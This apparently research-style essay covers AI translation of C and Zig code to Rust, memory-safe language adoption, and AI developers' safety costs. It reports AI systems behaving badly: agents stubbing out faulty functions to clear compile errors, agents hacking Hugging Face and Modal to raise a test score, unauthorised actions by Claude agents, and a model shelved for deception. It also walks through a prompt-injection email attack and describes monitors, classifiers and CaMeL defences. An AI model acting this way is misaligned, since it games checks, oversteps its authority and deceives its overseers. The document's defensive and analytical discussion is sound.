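While DARPA paid for research, IFP, a Washington think tank, wanted to start translating at once. *The Great Refactor*, which IFP published in August 2025, proposed a non-profit that would use AI to move 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust before 2030. The budget was $100 million, or $1 a line, with about 70 percent for expert staff. IFP expected checking the code to take more human time than translating it. The non-profit would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers and good tests, and persuade people to use the new versions.

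IFP estimated that this would save about $2 billion. It assumed that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, attackers exploit 0.5 percent of flaws, and each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million. The expected cost of a flaw is 0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000, so saving $2 billion means avoiding about 74,000 flaws, or 740 per million lines. That is close to Google's figure for C and C++, which is probably too high for ordinary old code. At 100 flaws per million lines, the saving would be $270 million, still well above the budget. But the saving depends on people installing the new libraries, and IFP named slow updating and a shortage of Rust expertise among the main risks.

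The Great Refactor is still a proposal. Since then, though, several teams have finished smaller translations.

### giflib and Bun

Google's security team used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library that reads and writes GIF images, in Rust. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents this as a way to replace C and C++ libraries that other software depends on. The team checked the translation by differential fuzzing, which runs both versions on the same odd inputs and compares the results. This is a good way to test an old library that has few tests, because the C version's output serves as the expected answer. The Rust version ran as fast as the original, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), but the AI's work still needed human oversight.

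The translation of Bun from Zig to Rust was much larger and is better documented. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a newer language that leaves memory management to the programmer, as C does. His team fuzzed Bun continuously and tested every change with a tool that detects memory errors, but still kept having to fix use-after-free errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used AI to replace all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5, so he has an interest in the translation's success.

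Sumner first spent about three hours with the model writing a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. Agents then read the whole program to work out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which manual memory management leaves unrecorded. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents worked at once on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them.

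The first full version didn't compile. It had about 16,000 errors, and at one stage the agents got rid of some by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner read their output and changed their instructions, but mostly left the code to them. Bun's tests were in TypeScript and ran equally well on the Zig and Rust versions, so he could use them to tell when the new program worked. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner accepted the new code once it passed every test on every platform.

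Users still found mistakes. The translation introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now didn't, and the team fixed them all. One involved an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied. A placeholder value in the new code made the error easier to trigger, and the Rust program crashed on real projects. Bun's Zig code ran without bounds checks on Mac and Linux, so the same error there would have written past the end of an array.

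Despite the added checks, the new version was 2 to 5 percent faster in Sumner's tests, partly because the compiler could now merge Rust code with the C++ around it. About 4 percent of the Rust was in unsafe blocks, roughly the same share as in Android's Rust code. But Bun also contains a lot of C and C++, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari, and the translation left all of it in place.

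Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy.

### What the cheaper translations paid for

The AI work on Bun cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. That leaves out Sumner's time and the 11 rounds of security review that followed. He thought three engineers who knew the code could have done the job by hand in about a year. At $250,000 each, they would have cost $750,000, or $1.40 a line.

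| Project | Old code | Cost | Cost per line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate for rewriting by hand | 1 billion lines | $1 trillion | $1,000 | Estimate |
| The Great Refactor | 100 million lines of C and C++ | $100 million | $1 | Proposal |
| Bun by hand, at $250,000 per engineer | 535,496 lines of Zig | $750,000 | $1.40 | Estimate |
| Bun by AI | 535,496 lines of Zig | $165,000 | $0.31 | In use |
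| curl by AI | 185,000 lines of C | $8,600 | $0.05 | Published, but not adopted by curl |

By this estimate, AI made the translation four to five times cheaper and more than 30 times faster. The speed probably mattered more. Sumner's team could not have gone a year without fixing bugs or adding features, and he wrote that without AI they would have kept the Zig code and gone on patching it. Much of the difficulty of switching was that a rewrite would have displaced other work. GitHub had a similar experience with a port that came to 800,000 lines of Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) called such a port unaffordable before AI agents.

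The gap between $1.40 and $1,000 a line is harder to explain. The two estimates must cover very different software or very different amounts of testing and deployment, so the higher one is not a reliable general price for rewriting by hand.

Bun was also an unusually good candidate for an AI rewrite. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thought that anyone repeating it would need a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing whether it would work. The Ladybird browser's port of part of its JavaScript engine fits this description. Kling (2026), who leads Ladybird, chose that part because it was fairly self-contained and well tested, and steered AI agents through hundreds of small requests. The port produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks and passed more than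 65,000 tests, according to Linuxiac's *Ladybird Starts Rewriting Its Browser Engine in Rust with Help from AI*.

Translating the Linux kernel's 30 million lines of C at Bun's price per line would cost about $9 million in computing. But no set of tests covers the kernel as well as Bun's tests cover Bun, since much of the kernel controls devices that few testers own. The kernel's maintainers would also have to accept the result, and some objected to a small Rust layer for one interface.

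Two AI rewrites of curl in Rust appeared in 2026, one of them reportedly for $8,600. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data, was amused but had no plans to switch (Stenberg, 2026, *Actual curl rewrites in rust*). He argued that writing the code once had never been the hard part. In the roughly three weeks that one rewrite took, curl's developers merged more than 300 changes, including over 200 bug fixes that the rewrites lacked. He wondered whether the rewrites' makers would keep up, though he conceded that they could translate each new change as it came.

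Stenberg also doubted that curl would gain much. Its developers confirmed 81 security flaws in the first ten and a half months of 2026, and he judged that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them, or 17 percent, far below the 70 percent that Microsoft and Chromium counted. By his estimate, even a perfect translation into Rust would have left the other 67. The percentage doesn't measure severity, though, and 14 flaws are still worth preventing in a program installed almost everywhere.

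### AI finds flaws in old and new code

AI has also made flaws quicker to find. Google uses two automatic systems to search new changes to V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. One is a fuzzer, and the other, Big Sleep, uses a language model that reads each day's changes and writes a test to demonstrate any bug it finds. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared their results from April to September 2026. After removing duplicates and reports that led to no fix, he counted 45 vulnerabilities from Big Sleep and 37 from the fuzzer. The AI's result is impressive because engineers had spent years building that fuzzer for this kind of program.

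Only 25 percent of the flaws the two systems reported were the same, although Groß thought this understated the overlap, which was about 60 percent in separate experiments. He recommended using both systems. His count does not distinguish memory-safety flaws from others.

Old code would need much less rewriting if AI found its flaws faster. With an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, 13.5 percent of flaws remain after five years. If AI cut the lifetime to one year, e^(−5), or 0.7 percent, would remain. This benefit depends on defenders finding the flaws first and being able to fix them in time. Popa and Flynn (2025) of Google DeepMind expected people to have trouble keeping up with the flaws AI finds, and introduced CodeMender, an AI agent that also repairs them. Small projects with one or two volunteers are most at risk of being overwhelmed by reports, so they have the most to gain from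 an agent that fixes what it reports.

Rust code has not escaped. In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab announced that an AI scanning system had helped it find several memory-safety flaws in Rust's standard library, which nearly all Rust programs use. Some allowed a program with no unsafe blocks of its own to cause undefined behaviour. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, traced the flaws to unsafe code that relied on something it should not have:

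- that other code would not "panic", Rust's term for stopping on an error, at a moment when data was only half updated
- that code supplied by the library's users would behave correctly
- that the system underneath would do what the library expected

In December, Anthropic's researchers reported a flaw in the Rust compiler itself. They had asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code really is safe, and it produced dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that contained no unsafe blocks but still read freed memory, and the compiler had been accepting such programs for more than seven years. According to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), the same project found more than 100 flaws in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

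These discoveries weaken the claim that safe Rust cannot break memory safety, but they barely weaken the case for using it. The flaws in the standard library are in its unsafe code, and once the Rust developers fix one, every program gets the fix when somebody recompiles it. In a C program, programmers have to fix the same kind of mistake separately in each place it occurs.

The numbers of flaws listed for Rust and C libraries are also not comparable. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, points out that programmers in the two languages treat potential memory errors differently. If any caller, however contrived, can make a safe Rust function corrupt memory, Rust programmers consider the library at fault. Callers can misuse almost any C function in this way, and C programmers normally blame the caller. The Rust library therefore gets a public vulnerability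 entry for a problem that nobody would have listed in C.

### Will cheaper code mean more flaws?

Optimists expect AI to remove the main obstacle to safe languages. IFP thinks AI can shift the balance from attackers towards defenders, because translating code prevents a whole class of flaws rather than one flaw at a time. Matsakis, a career language designer, expects programmers and language design to remain useful, and wants to make Rust even better suited to AI agents.

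Peter Sewell and Jean Pichon-Pharabod, who study how to specify and verify computer systems, are much less hopeful in *Escaping the Quicksand* (August 2026). They accept that AI translation might reduce the dependence on old languages, but they expect cheaper coding to produce ever larger programs, and therefore more mistakes for attackers to use. AI agents write code much as people do, by testing it and fixing what fails, and tests cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a program might meet. AI will find some of the remaining flaws, but attackers can use it too, and programmers may lose the knowledge they would need when the AI fails. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod also consider it infeasible to replace all the C and C++ in use, and expect other kinds of flaw to become more prominent even if somebody did.

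The amount of growth that would cancel the benefit of a safe language depends on the program. Suppose that 70 percent of a program's flaws involve memory safety and that a translation removes them all. If other flaws stay equally common per line, the program has to grow to 3.3 times its original size to have as many flaws as before. In curl, where the share is 17 percent, growth of 21 percent would be enough. The new flaws would probably be less serious on average.

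Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has already had the kind of flaw that Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod have in mind. It has been adopting Rust versions of basic commands, but release 26.04 kept the old GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`, which copy, move and delete files. The consultancy corrode attributes this to a group of flaws that an audit found in the Rust code. The Rust commands checked a file by name and then acted on the same name, which might by then refer to a different file. Rust's compiler does not prevent this kind of error.

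No one has yet measured whether AI is making software as a whole more or less secure. The finished translations show that AI can convert a well-tested program of half a million lines quickly and cheaply. This is compatible with the pessimists' argument, which is about programs with poor tests, including much old C code. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod want programmers to write precise specifications that a computer can check a program against, at first for only parts of the program. An AI agent could then test its work on inputs that nobody had thought to include in the tests, and might eventually prove some of it correct. They say programmers can start writing and using such specifications with existing tools, but that proofs for real systems need years of shared work on exact definitions of languages and processors, which no single company has much reason to pay for.

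## How fast memory-safe languages spread, and what set the pace

Most projects that move to a memory-safe language use it for new code and leave the old code in place. Few replace all their old code quickly, as Bun's team did when it replaced its Zig code in 11 days. The memory-safe share of new code can therefore rise quickly while the memory-safe share of all code in use hardly changes.

### Why old code lingers

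Suppose a program has 10 million lines, all in C, and doubles in size every six years. From today, programmers write every new line in Rust and delete nothing. After six years the program has 20 million lines, and half of them are still unsafe. After twelve years it has 40 million, and a quarter are unsafe. The unsafe share after t years is 2^(−t/6), so after one year 89 percent of the program is still C.

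Large teams switch gradually, and Google assumed in its simulation that the change would take ten years. If the safe share of new code rises steadily from zero to 100 percent over that time, programmers add another 8.8 million lines of C. By the end, the program has 31.7 million lines, of which 18.8 million (59 percent) are unsafe. The unsafe share falls to half about eleven and a half years after the change began, and to a quarter six years after that.

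A program that grows more slowly takes longer to become mostly memory-safe. The Linux kernel's source code doubled between 2015 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025). At that rate, even if all new code were memory-safe from now on, half the code would still be unsafe after ten years and a quarter after twenty. AI may now be speeding up the growth. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports that the kernel had 31.4 million lines of code at the start of November, about 3 percent more than four months earlier. At that pace, it would double in roughly eight years. But faster growth reduces the unsafe share only if the new code is safe, and most of Linux's new code is C.

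Rewriting existing code can speed up the move to memory-safe languages. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) lists Ubuntu, Bun, GitHub and Cloudflare as having replaced working code with Rust, while Linux, Windows, Android and Git keep their C code and add Rust around it. Ubuntu moved `cp`, `mv` and `rm` to Rust in release 26.10, after holding them back in 26.04.

In an early 2025 article introduced on Light Blue Touchpaper, 21 researchers wrote that they expected the whole transition to take several decades. Under their candidate timeline, nearly all new security-critical systems would have strong memory safety by 2037, and nearly all other new systems would have it within the following decade. The article was published before AI had translated any codebase as large as Bun's.

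### How much of the code in use is unsafe

The best public count of memory-unsafe code covers open-source software. *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024), by CISA and other US, Australian and Canadian agencies, counted lines of code in 172 projects that an industry group considers critical. It classed C, C++, assembly and a few other languages as unsafe. Ninety of the projects (52 percent) contained code in these languages, which made up 55 percent of all lines counted.

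Even a project with a single C file counts towards the 52 percent. Only 47 projects, or 27 percent, had more than half of their code in memory-unsafe languages, and half of the projects had 25 or fewer lines of such code.

The 55 percent is too high for a different reason. The list contains the Linux kernel four times: the main version, one for work on virtual machines, and two for small devices, each with more than 22 million lines. Counting the kernel once removes about 75 million lines, 71 million of them unsafe, and lowers the unsafe share to 43 percent.

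Kinds of software still differ sharply in how much of their code is written in memory-unsafe languages. The web server nginx was 99 percent unsafe, the Linux kernel 95 percent, curl 77 percent and Chromium 51 percent. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, had about 9,000 unsafe lines in 5 million, and the blogging software WordPress had none. The count includes test code, and browser makers write many of their tests in JavaScript, so the unsafe share of the version of Chromium that people install is probably higher.

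Programs written in memory-safe languages also depend on memory-unsafe code. Home Assistant, which controls household devices, is written in Python and had no unsafe lines of its own, but its 44 declared dependencies brought in 44,000. CISA checked the dependencies of only three projects and did not trace every indirect dependency, leaving out OpenSSL, for instance.

Android has moved further than Linux, but most of its code is still in memory-unsafe languages. C, C++ and assembly make up more than 70 percent of the platform's code, according to an undated passage in the Android Open Source Project's documentation, and Google confirmed in 2024 that the majority was still memory-unsafe. These shares overstate the danger, because developers have usually fixed most of the flaws in the oldest code.

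Rust's share of the Linux kernel is tiny but growing fast. sk's blog post *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* counted 114,347 lines of Rust among 30.5 million lines of code in June 2026, or about 0.4 percent. That is more than twice the figure from Xu and colleagues, probably because it includes ready-made libraries that the developers copied in. LWN reader tux3 (2026) found in *Lines by C vs Rust* that Rust's share had jumped from 0.14 to 0.30 percent in a single release. Ojeda (2026) replied that Rust had more than quadrupled in a year, even excluding the copied libraries.

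Chromium and Windows have no published Rust share. Vander Stoep reported that Chromium had replaced its decoders for PNG images, web fonts and JSON data with Rust versions. These are small parts of a browser, but they handle data from untrusted sources. Microsoft engineer Victor Ciura says in the Rust Foundation's *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft* that "C++ still dominates after decades of development" at the company.

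### How much of the new code is safe

Figures for new code are scarcer because someone must go through a project's history to get them. The table counts from the first safe language that programmers widely considered suitable for the job.

| Kind of software | Usable safe language | First serious use | Half of new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business applications | 1995 (Java) | By 1999 | By 2006 |
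| Android's lower layers (Google's own code) | 2015 (Rust 1.0) | 2021 | 2024 to 2025 |
| Web browsers | 2015 | 2017 (Firefox) | No figure |
| Windows | 2015 | 2023 (test versions of the kernel) | No figure |
| Linux kernel | 2015 | 2022 to 2025 | Not reached |

Business applications took about eleven years to move to memory-safe languages after Java arrived, and Android's lower layers took nine or ten after Rust arrived. Google only began to shift Android's new code around 2019, so about half of Android's delay passed before the work started. The shift itself took about five years.

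Perhaps one in 20 new lines in the Linux kernel is Rust, four years after the kernel first accepted the language. By tux3's count, the kernel grew by about 330,000 lines between versions 6.16 and 6.18, and 22,000 of those, or 7 percent, were Rust. Comparing his figures for version 6.19 with sk's for 7.2, from the same counting tool, gives about 3 percent. Both percentages are rough. They are net of deletions, so the removal of old drivers hides some of the new C, while huge generated files for graphics chips inflate the C total.

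Slashdot's *Rust is Now a 'Tier One' Language at Microsoft* (2026) relayed in September that Microsoft had made Rust a "Tier-1" language for internal use, alongside C++, C# and TypeScript. Teams that pick Rust now get supported tools from the programmer's laptop to the finished product, and more than 100 of the company's code repositories already use a new Rust compiler component that shares its final stage with Microsoft's C++ compiler. The status makes Rust easier to choose but doesn't require anyone to use it. In September 2022, four years before Rust gained equal standing at Microsoft, the chief technology officer of the company's cloud business, Mark Russinovich, had gone much further by saying it was time to stop starting new projects in C and C++, as Thurrott's *Russinovich* recalled.

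Language surveys do not help much in measuring how fast memory-safe languages spread. Rust was the most highly rated language, at 72 percent, in the latest survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but Techzine reported this in an article about Rust's adoption levelling off. The Rust project's survey got 7,156 complete responses, slightly fewer than the year before, and most answers changed by less than a percentage point. Its respondents are people interested in Rust, and Rust Blog's *2025 State of Rust Survey Results* (2026) warns against extrapolating from them. General surveys also include web and data programmers, who have used memory-safe languages for decades without thinking about memory.

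### Prevention is hard to sell

The sociologist Everett Rogers, who wrote *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), would have called a memory-safe language a preventive innovation, something people adopt now to make a bad event less likely later. Seat belts are another example. He argued that such innovations spread unusually slowly. The reward comes late or never and consists of something not happening, so even a satisfied user can't be sure the innovation did anything.

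Rogers thought the speed of adoption depended mainly on how people saw five properties of an innovation: its advantage over what they already had, its fit with their habits and equipment, its complexity, how easily they could try it on a small scale, and how visible its results were. For a programmer on a large C program in 2005, a memory-safe language did badly on all five. Rust did better on some of them, because programmers could try it in one component and it ran about as fast as C, but it was hard to learn and still fitted awkwardly with old code.

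Rogers's account also helps explain why Java spread faster. Programmers could see within weeks that they were spending less time hunting for bugs, so nobody had to promote Java as a way to prevent future problems. At Android, Google's records of flaws and rollbacks made the benefit of memory-safe code visible.

But preventive measures can also spread quickly. Encrypting web traffic is preventive, since most site owners never learn whether anyone was listening. Browsers could do it from the mid-1990s, yet around the end of 2015 fewer than 40 percent of the pages people loaded were encrypted, according to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that used data from Firefox. The share rose to about 58 percent by mid-2017 and about 81 percent by early 2020.

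The sudden change is better explained by how much cheaper and easier it became to switch to encryption. A site needs a certificate to prove its identity, and owners had usually had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt opened a service that issued free certificates, which a program could install and renew automatically. The processor time needed to run encryption can't explain the change, at least for large sites, because it was already small. Google's Adam Langley reported in 2010, after Gmail had turned on encryption for everyone, that it took less than 1 percent of the processor time on the company's front-line servers.

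Free certificates from Let's Encrypt were one of several causes of the rise in encrypted sites. Google had given encrypted sites a slight advantage in its search results since 2014, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser marked every unencrypted page "Not secure". Hosting companies also turned on encryption for many customers at once. Because these efforts overlapped, nobody can say exactly how much of the rise came from free certificates.

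Memory-safe languages have been harder to adopt than web encryption, which site owners could add without rewriting their sites. Moving to a safe language means changing the program itself. There is also less pressure to switch, since browsers don't warn users when a website's server is written in C. AI translation could make the move easier for some well-tested programs, as automatic certificates did for website encryption, but somebody still has to check the new program and agree to maintain it.

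### Weighing the causes

Six explanations for the pace have come up repeatedly: runtime overhead, a way to switch gradually, visible damage, an owner who both pays for the change and benefits from it, faster development, and official pressure. The table compares cases where programmers changed language with cases where they mostly didn't. Several entries are judgements that others might make differently.

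| Case | Low running cost | Gradual path | Visible damage | Owner pays and benefits | Faster development | Official pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business software, 1995–2006 | No, but affordable | Yes | Little | Often | Yes | No | Most new code |
| Firefox's style engine, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | No | One component |
| Android's lower layers, from 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Only from 2022 | About half of new code |
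| Windows, 2001–2014 | No | Difficult | Severe | Partly | Unknown | No | Almost no change |
| OpenSSL, after Heartbleed | Yes, from 2015 | Difficult | Severe | No | Unknown | Only from 2022 | Still mainly C |
| Linux kernel, from 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes | Under 1% of all code |

Visible damage did surprisingly little to speed the spread of memory-safe languages. The worms of 2001 to 2003 and Heartbleed were among the most public software failures, and both led to a lot of security work. But people chose fixes they could make soon, such as patches, mitigations and better testing. Disasters seem to increase spending on security without determining how people spend the money.

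Official pressure cannot have been necessary, because the earliest changes came before the agencies' campaign, and it hasn't been enough for Linux.

Runtime overhead that the software's owner can tolerate looks close to necessary for adoption. No kernel or browser maker in these cases moved its core code to a language with a garbage collector, and the move to safe languages began within a few years of Rust 1.0. Sometimes the safe version used fewer resources. Google (2024) reported that Android's ultra-wideband module used less memory in Rust. Tolerance for overhead varies, though. Companies that used Java accepted much heavier memory use than any phone maker would have.

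But low runtime overhead clearly isn't enough for fast adoption, because Rust has been available to everyone since 2015. Android's lower layers and the Linux kernel offer the most useful comparison. Both need speed and direct control of hardware, both could add Rust piece by piece, and they run on the same phones. Four years after Google announced Rust support in Android, Rust made up about half of the new low-level code written by Android's own programmers. Four years after Linux accepted Rust, its share there was around 5 percent.

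Ownership is the most likely reason for that gap. Google could decide once to use Rust and collect the savings itself, whereas a Linux maintainer who accepts Rust takes on work that mostly benefits phone makers and their customers. The comparison is imperfect because kernel code is harder to wrap in safe Rust, the kernel has to run on old processors that Rust's compiler doesn't support, and Google's figures leave out code from chip and device makers.

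Being able to switch gradually also mattered. Nearly every large change was gradual, and Bun, the main exception, needed AI to switch all at once. A 21-author paper introduced on Light Blue Touchpaper argues that a sudden switch is unattractive mainly because it takes engineers away from building features customers are asking for, which matters more than the money spent on switching. Adding safe code alongside the old lets a company keep shipping those features.

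Faster development helped to sell Java from the beginning. Google, however, adopted Rust for security and measured the gains in development speed only afterwards, so those gains can't have started the change, though they probably kept it going. In a 2022 survey that Vander Stoep cites, Google's engineers described Rust code as easier to review and more likely to be correct, well before the rollback figures supported their view.

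Six cases are too few to separate these causes, especially as Google had almost all of them at once. Cheap AI translation will make a better test because it makes switching cheaper for everyone without changing who benefits. The early signs are mixed. Bun's owner paid for the translation and had fewer bugs to fix afterwards, while curl's developers turned down a free Rust version.

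## What AI developers have paid for safety so far

AI companies have been adding safety measures to widely used products for only a few years, and they seldom publish figures on the drawbacks. The available figures cover extra computing, tasks that a safer system can no longer do, and delays to training or release. Nearly all of them come from safeguards added to ordinary language models, and none shows whether a company would pay for a new and more expensive kind of AI.

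### Checking every answer

Anthropic has published some of the clearest figures on what a safety measure costs to run. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers, and block exchanges about subjects such as chemical weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Anthropic uses a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content, to train the classifiers.

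The classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's website, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Very few people in such a sample are likely to be building weapons, so most of the 19 extra refusals were probably mistakes. Even after Anthropic reduced the computing overhead by building the classifiers from a smaller Claude model, it was more than twice the 10 percent that supposedly limits the adoption of protections for C.

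Anthropic's researchers then greatly reduced the computing these checks need by running them in two stages. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a very small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange, and a larger classifier examines only the exchanges that the detector flags. If the classifier takes 25 percent as much computing as the answer itself, and the detector takes 0.5 percent, running the classifier on every exchange would add 25 percent. Running the detector on every exchange and the classifier only on the 2 percent that the detector flags would add 0.5 + 0.02 × 25 = 1 percent.

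These numbers are invented, but the real two-stage system used about a fortieth as much computing as the researchers' baseline design, which checked every exchange with a large classifier. It refused 0.05 percent of real requests and was also the hardest to break of the systems the researchers compared. Attackers found no single jailbreak that could get reasonably detailed answers to all eight of the test's dangerous questions.

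Anthropic chose to use classifiers and pays for the computing, though it may pass some of this on in its prices. The classifiers also cause wrongful refusals, which probably affect mostly chemists and biologists with legitimate questions. The main beneficiaries are people whom a weapon might have harmed, and most of them aren't Anthropic's customers. Ross Anderson's account of software security would predict that a company underinvests in this kind of protection. Anthropic's own concern about misuse seems to be the main reason it didn't wait for customers to ask.

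OpenAI has accepted a similar running cost inside the company. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's models during training and testing for signs of hacking, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. Small detectors check every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's whole sequence of actions and its written reasoning. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

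OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored, though this varies a lot. At that rate, monitoring half of a company's computing would add 10 percent to the total. OpenAI requires monitoring when its more capable models use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing well. In August 2026 it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, its most capable model at the time.

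### CaMeL restricts what an agent can do

Like the mitigations for C, classifiers and monitors are meant to catch bad behaviour that the underlying system still allows. CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), is closer to a memory-safe language. It is designed to protect AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

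Suppose a user tells an agent to send the March report to the address in Anna's latest email. An ordinary agent reads the email and chooses its next step based on what it has read, so a hidden line telling it to forward the user's passwords may work. CaMeL divides the job between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan: find Anna's email, extract the address, find the report, send it. The second, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address. The hidden line may affect its output, but this model can't forward the passwords, and the plan contains no step for doing so.

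An attacker could still make the second model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore runs the plan through a program that records where each piece of data came from and checks a set of security rules before every action. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a changed recipient address as an example of an attack that these rules can block. The program has recorded that the address came from an email, which anyone could have written, and a rule may forbid sending a private file to such an address.

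CaMeL's protection makes an agent somewhat less capable. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of everyday office tasks with and without attacks. An agent using CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. Some of this loss follows from the design. If a user asks the agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in an email, the model that plans the work would have to read the email, which CaMeL prevents.

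*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on attacks that spread between agents, describes this loss as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeL was much more secure than simpler defences, such as repeating the user's request after each piece of outside text. But all these results come from a benchmark, and it is unclear whether any company has put CaMeL into a product. Users would have to accept more failed tasks, and someone would have to write security rules for each tool.

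CaMeL is the only one of these measures that restricts an AI system by design, and even its restrictions are in the software around ordinary language models. So a developer could adopt it without training a new model or giving up an old one.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and of Modal Labs, a computing company. They were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in July.

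The table lists the main interruptions the two companies have disclosed. OpenAI described its own interruptions in the August post, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), and in *Managing frontier AI risk*, except for the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in September.

| Time in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
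| By July | OpenAI | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | Unclear | Failures that earlier tests had missed |
| From July | Anthropic | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its agents |
| By August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Poor results in alignment tests |
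| September to October | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Higher standards for security and alignment |

The companies haven't said how much these delays cost. OpenAI wrote in August that stronger security for its research had brought "great cost and delays". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra projects had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

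Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet set security goals before returning to its old job. Customers therefore had to wait longer for new features.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI lost whatever the model would have earned before its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. But customers don't want an agent that deceives them, so it's hard to say how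 much of the decision was a sacrifice for safety and how much was ordinary quality control.

Incidents and the companies' own rules led to most of these decisions. OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model to reach that level. Neither company said that a law had made it pause.

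The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. Such a ban costs a company more directly than a pause in training, because it stops sales of a finished product.

A company also has to consider its rivals. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. If two competitors slow down by similar amounts, neither falls far behind the other, though both may lose ground to other companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these pauses were a good first step, but that the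 industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's decision to move a model's pretraining from November to January is the best evidence that a developer will slow down without an accident to force it. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and wrote that no incident or suspected incident lay behind it. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights, the numbers that define it, harder to steal.

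Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures caught up. The release pause probably costs more in the short run than the training delay, since Anthropic can't sell a model widely before its general release.

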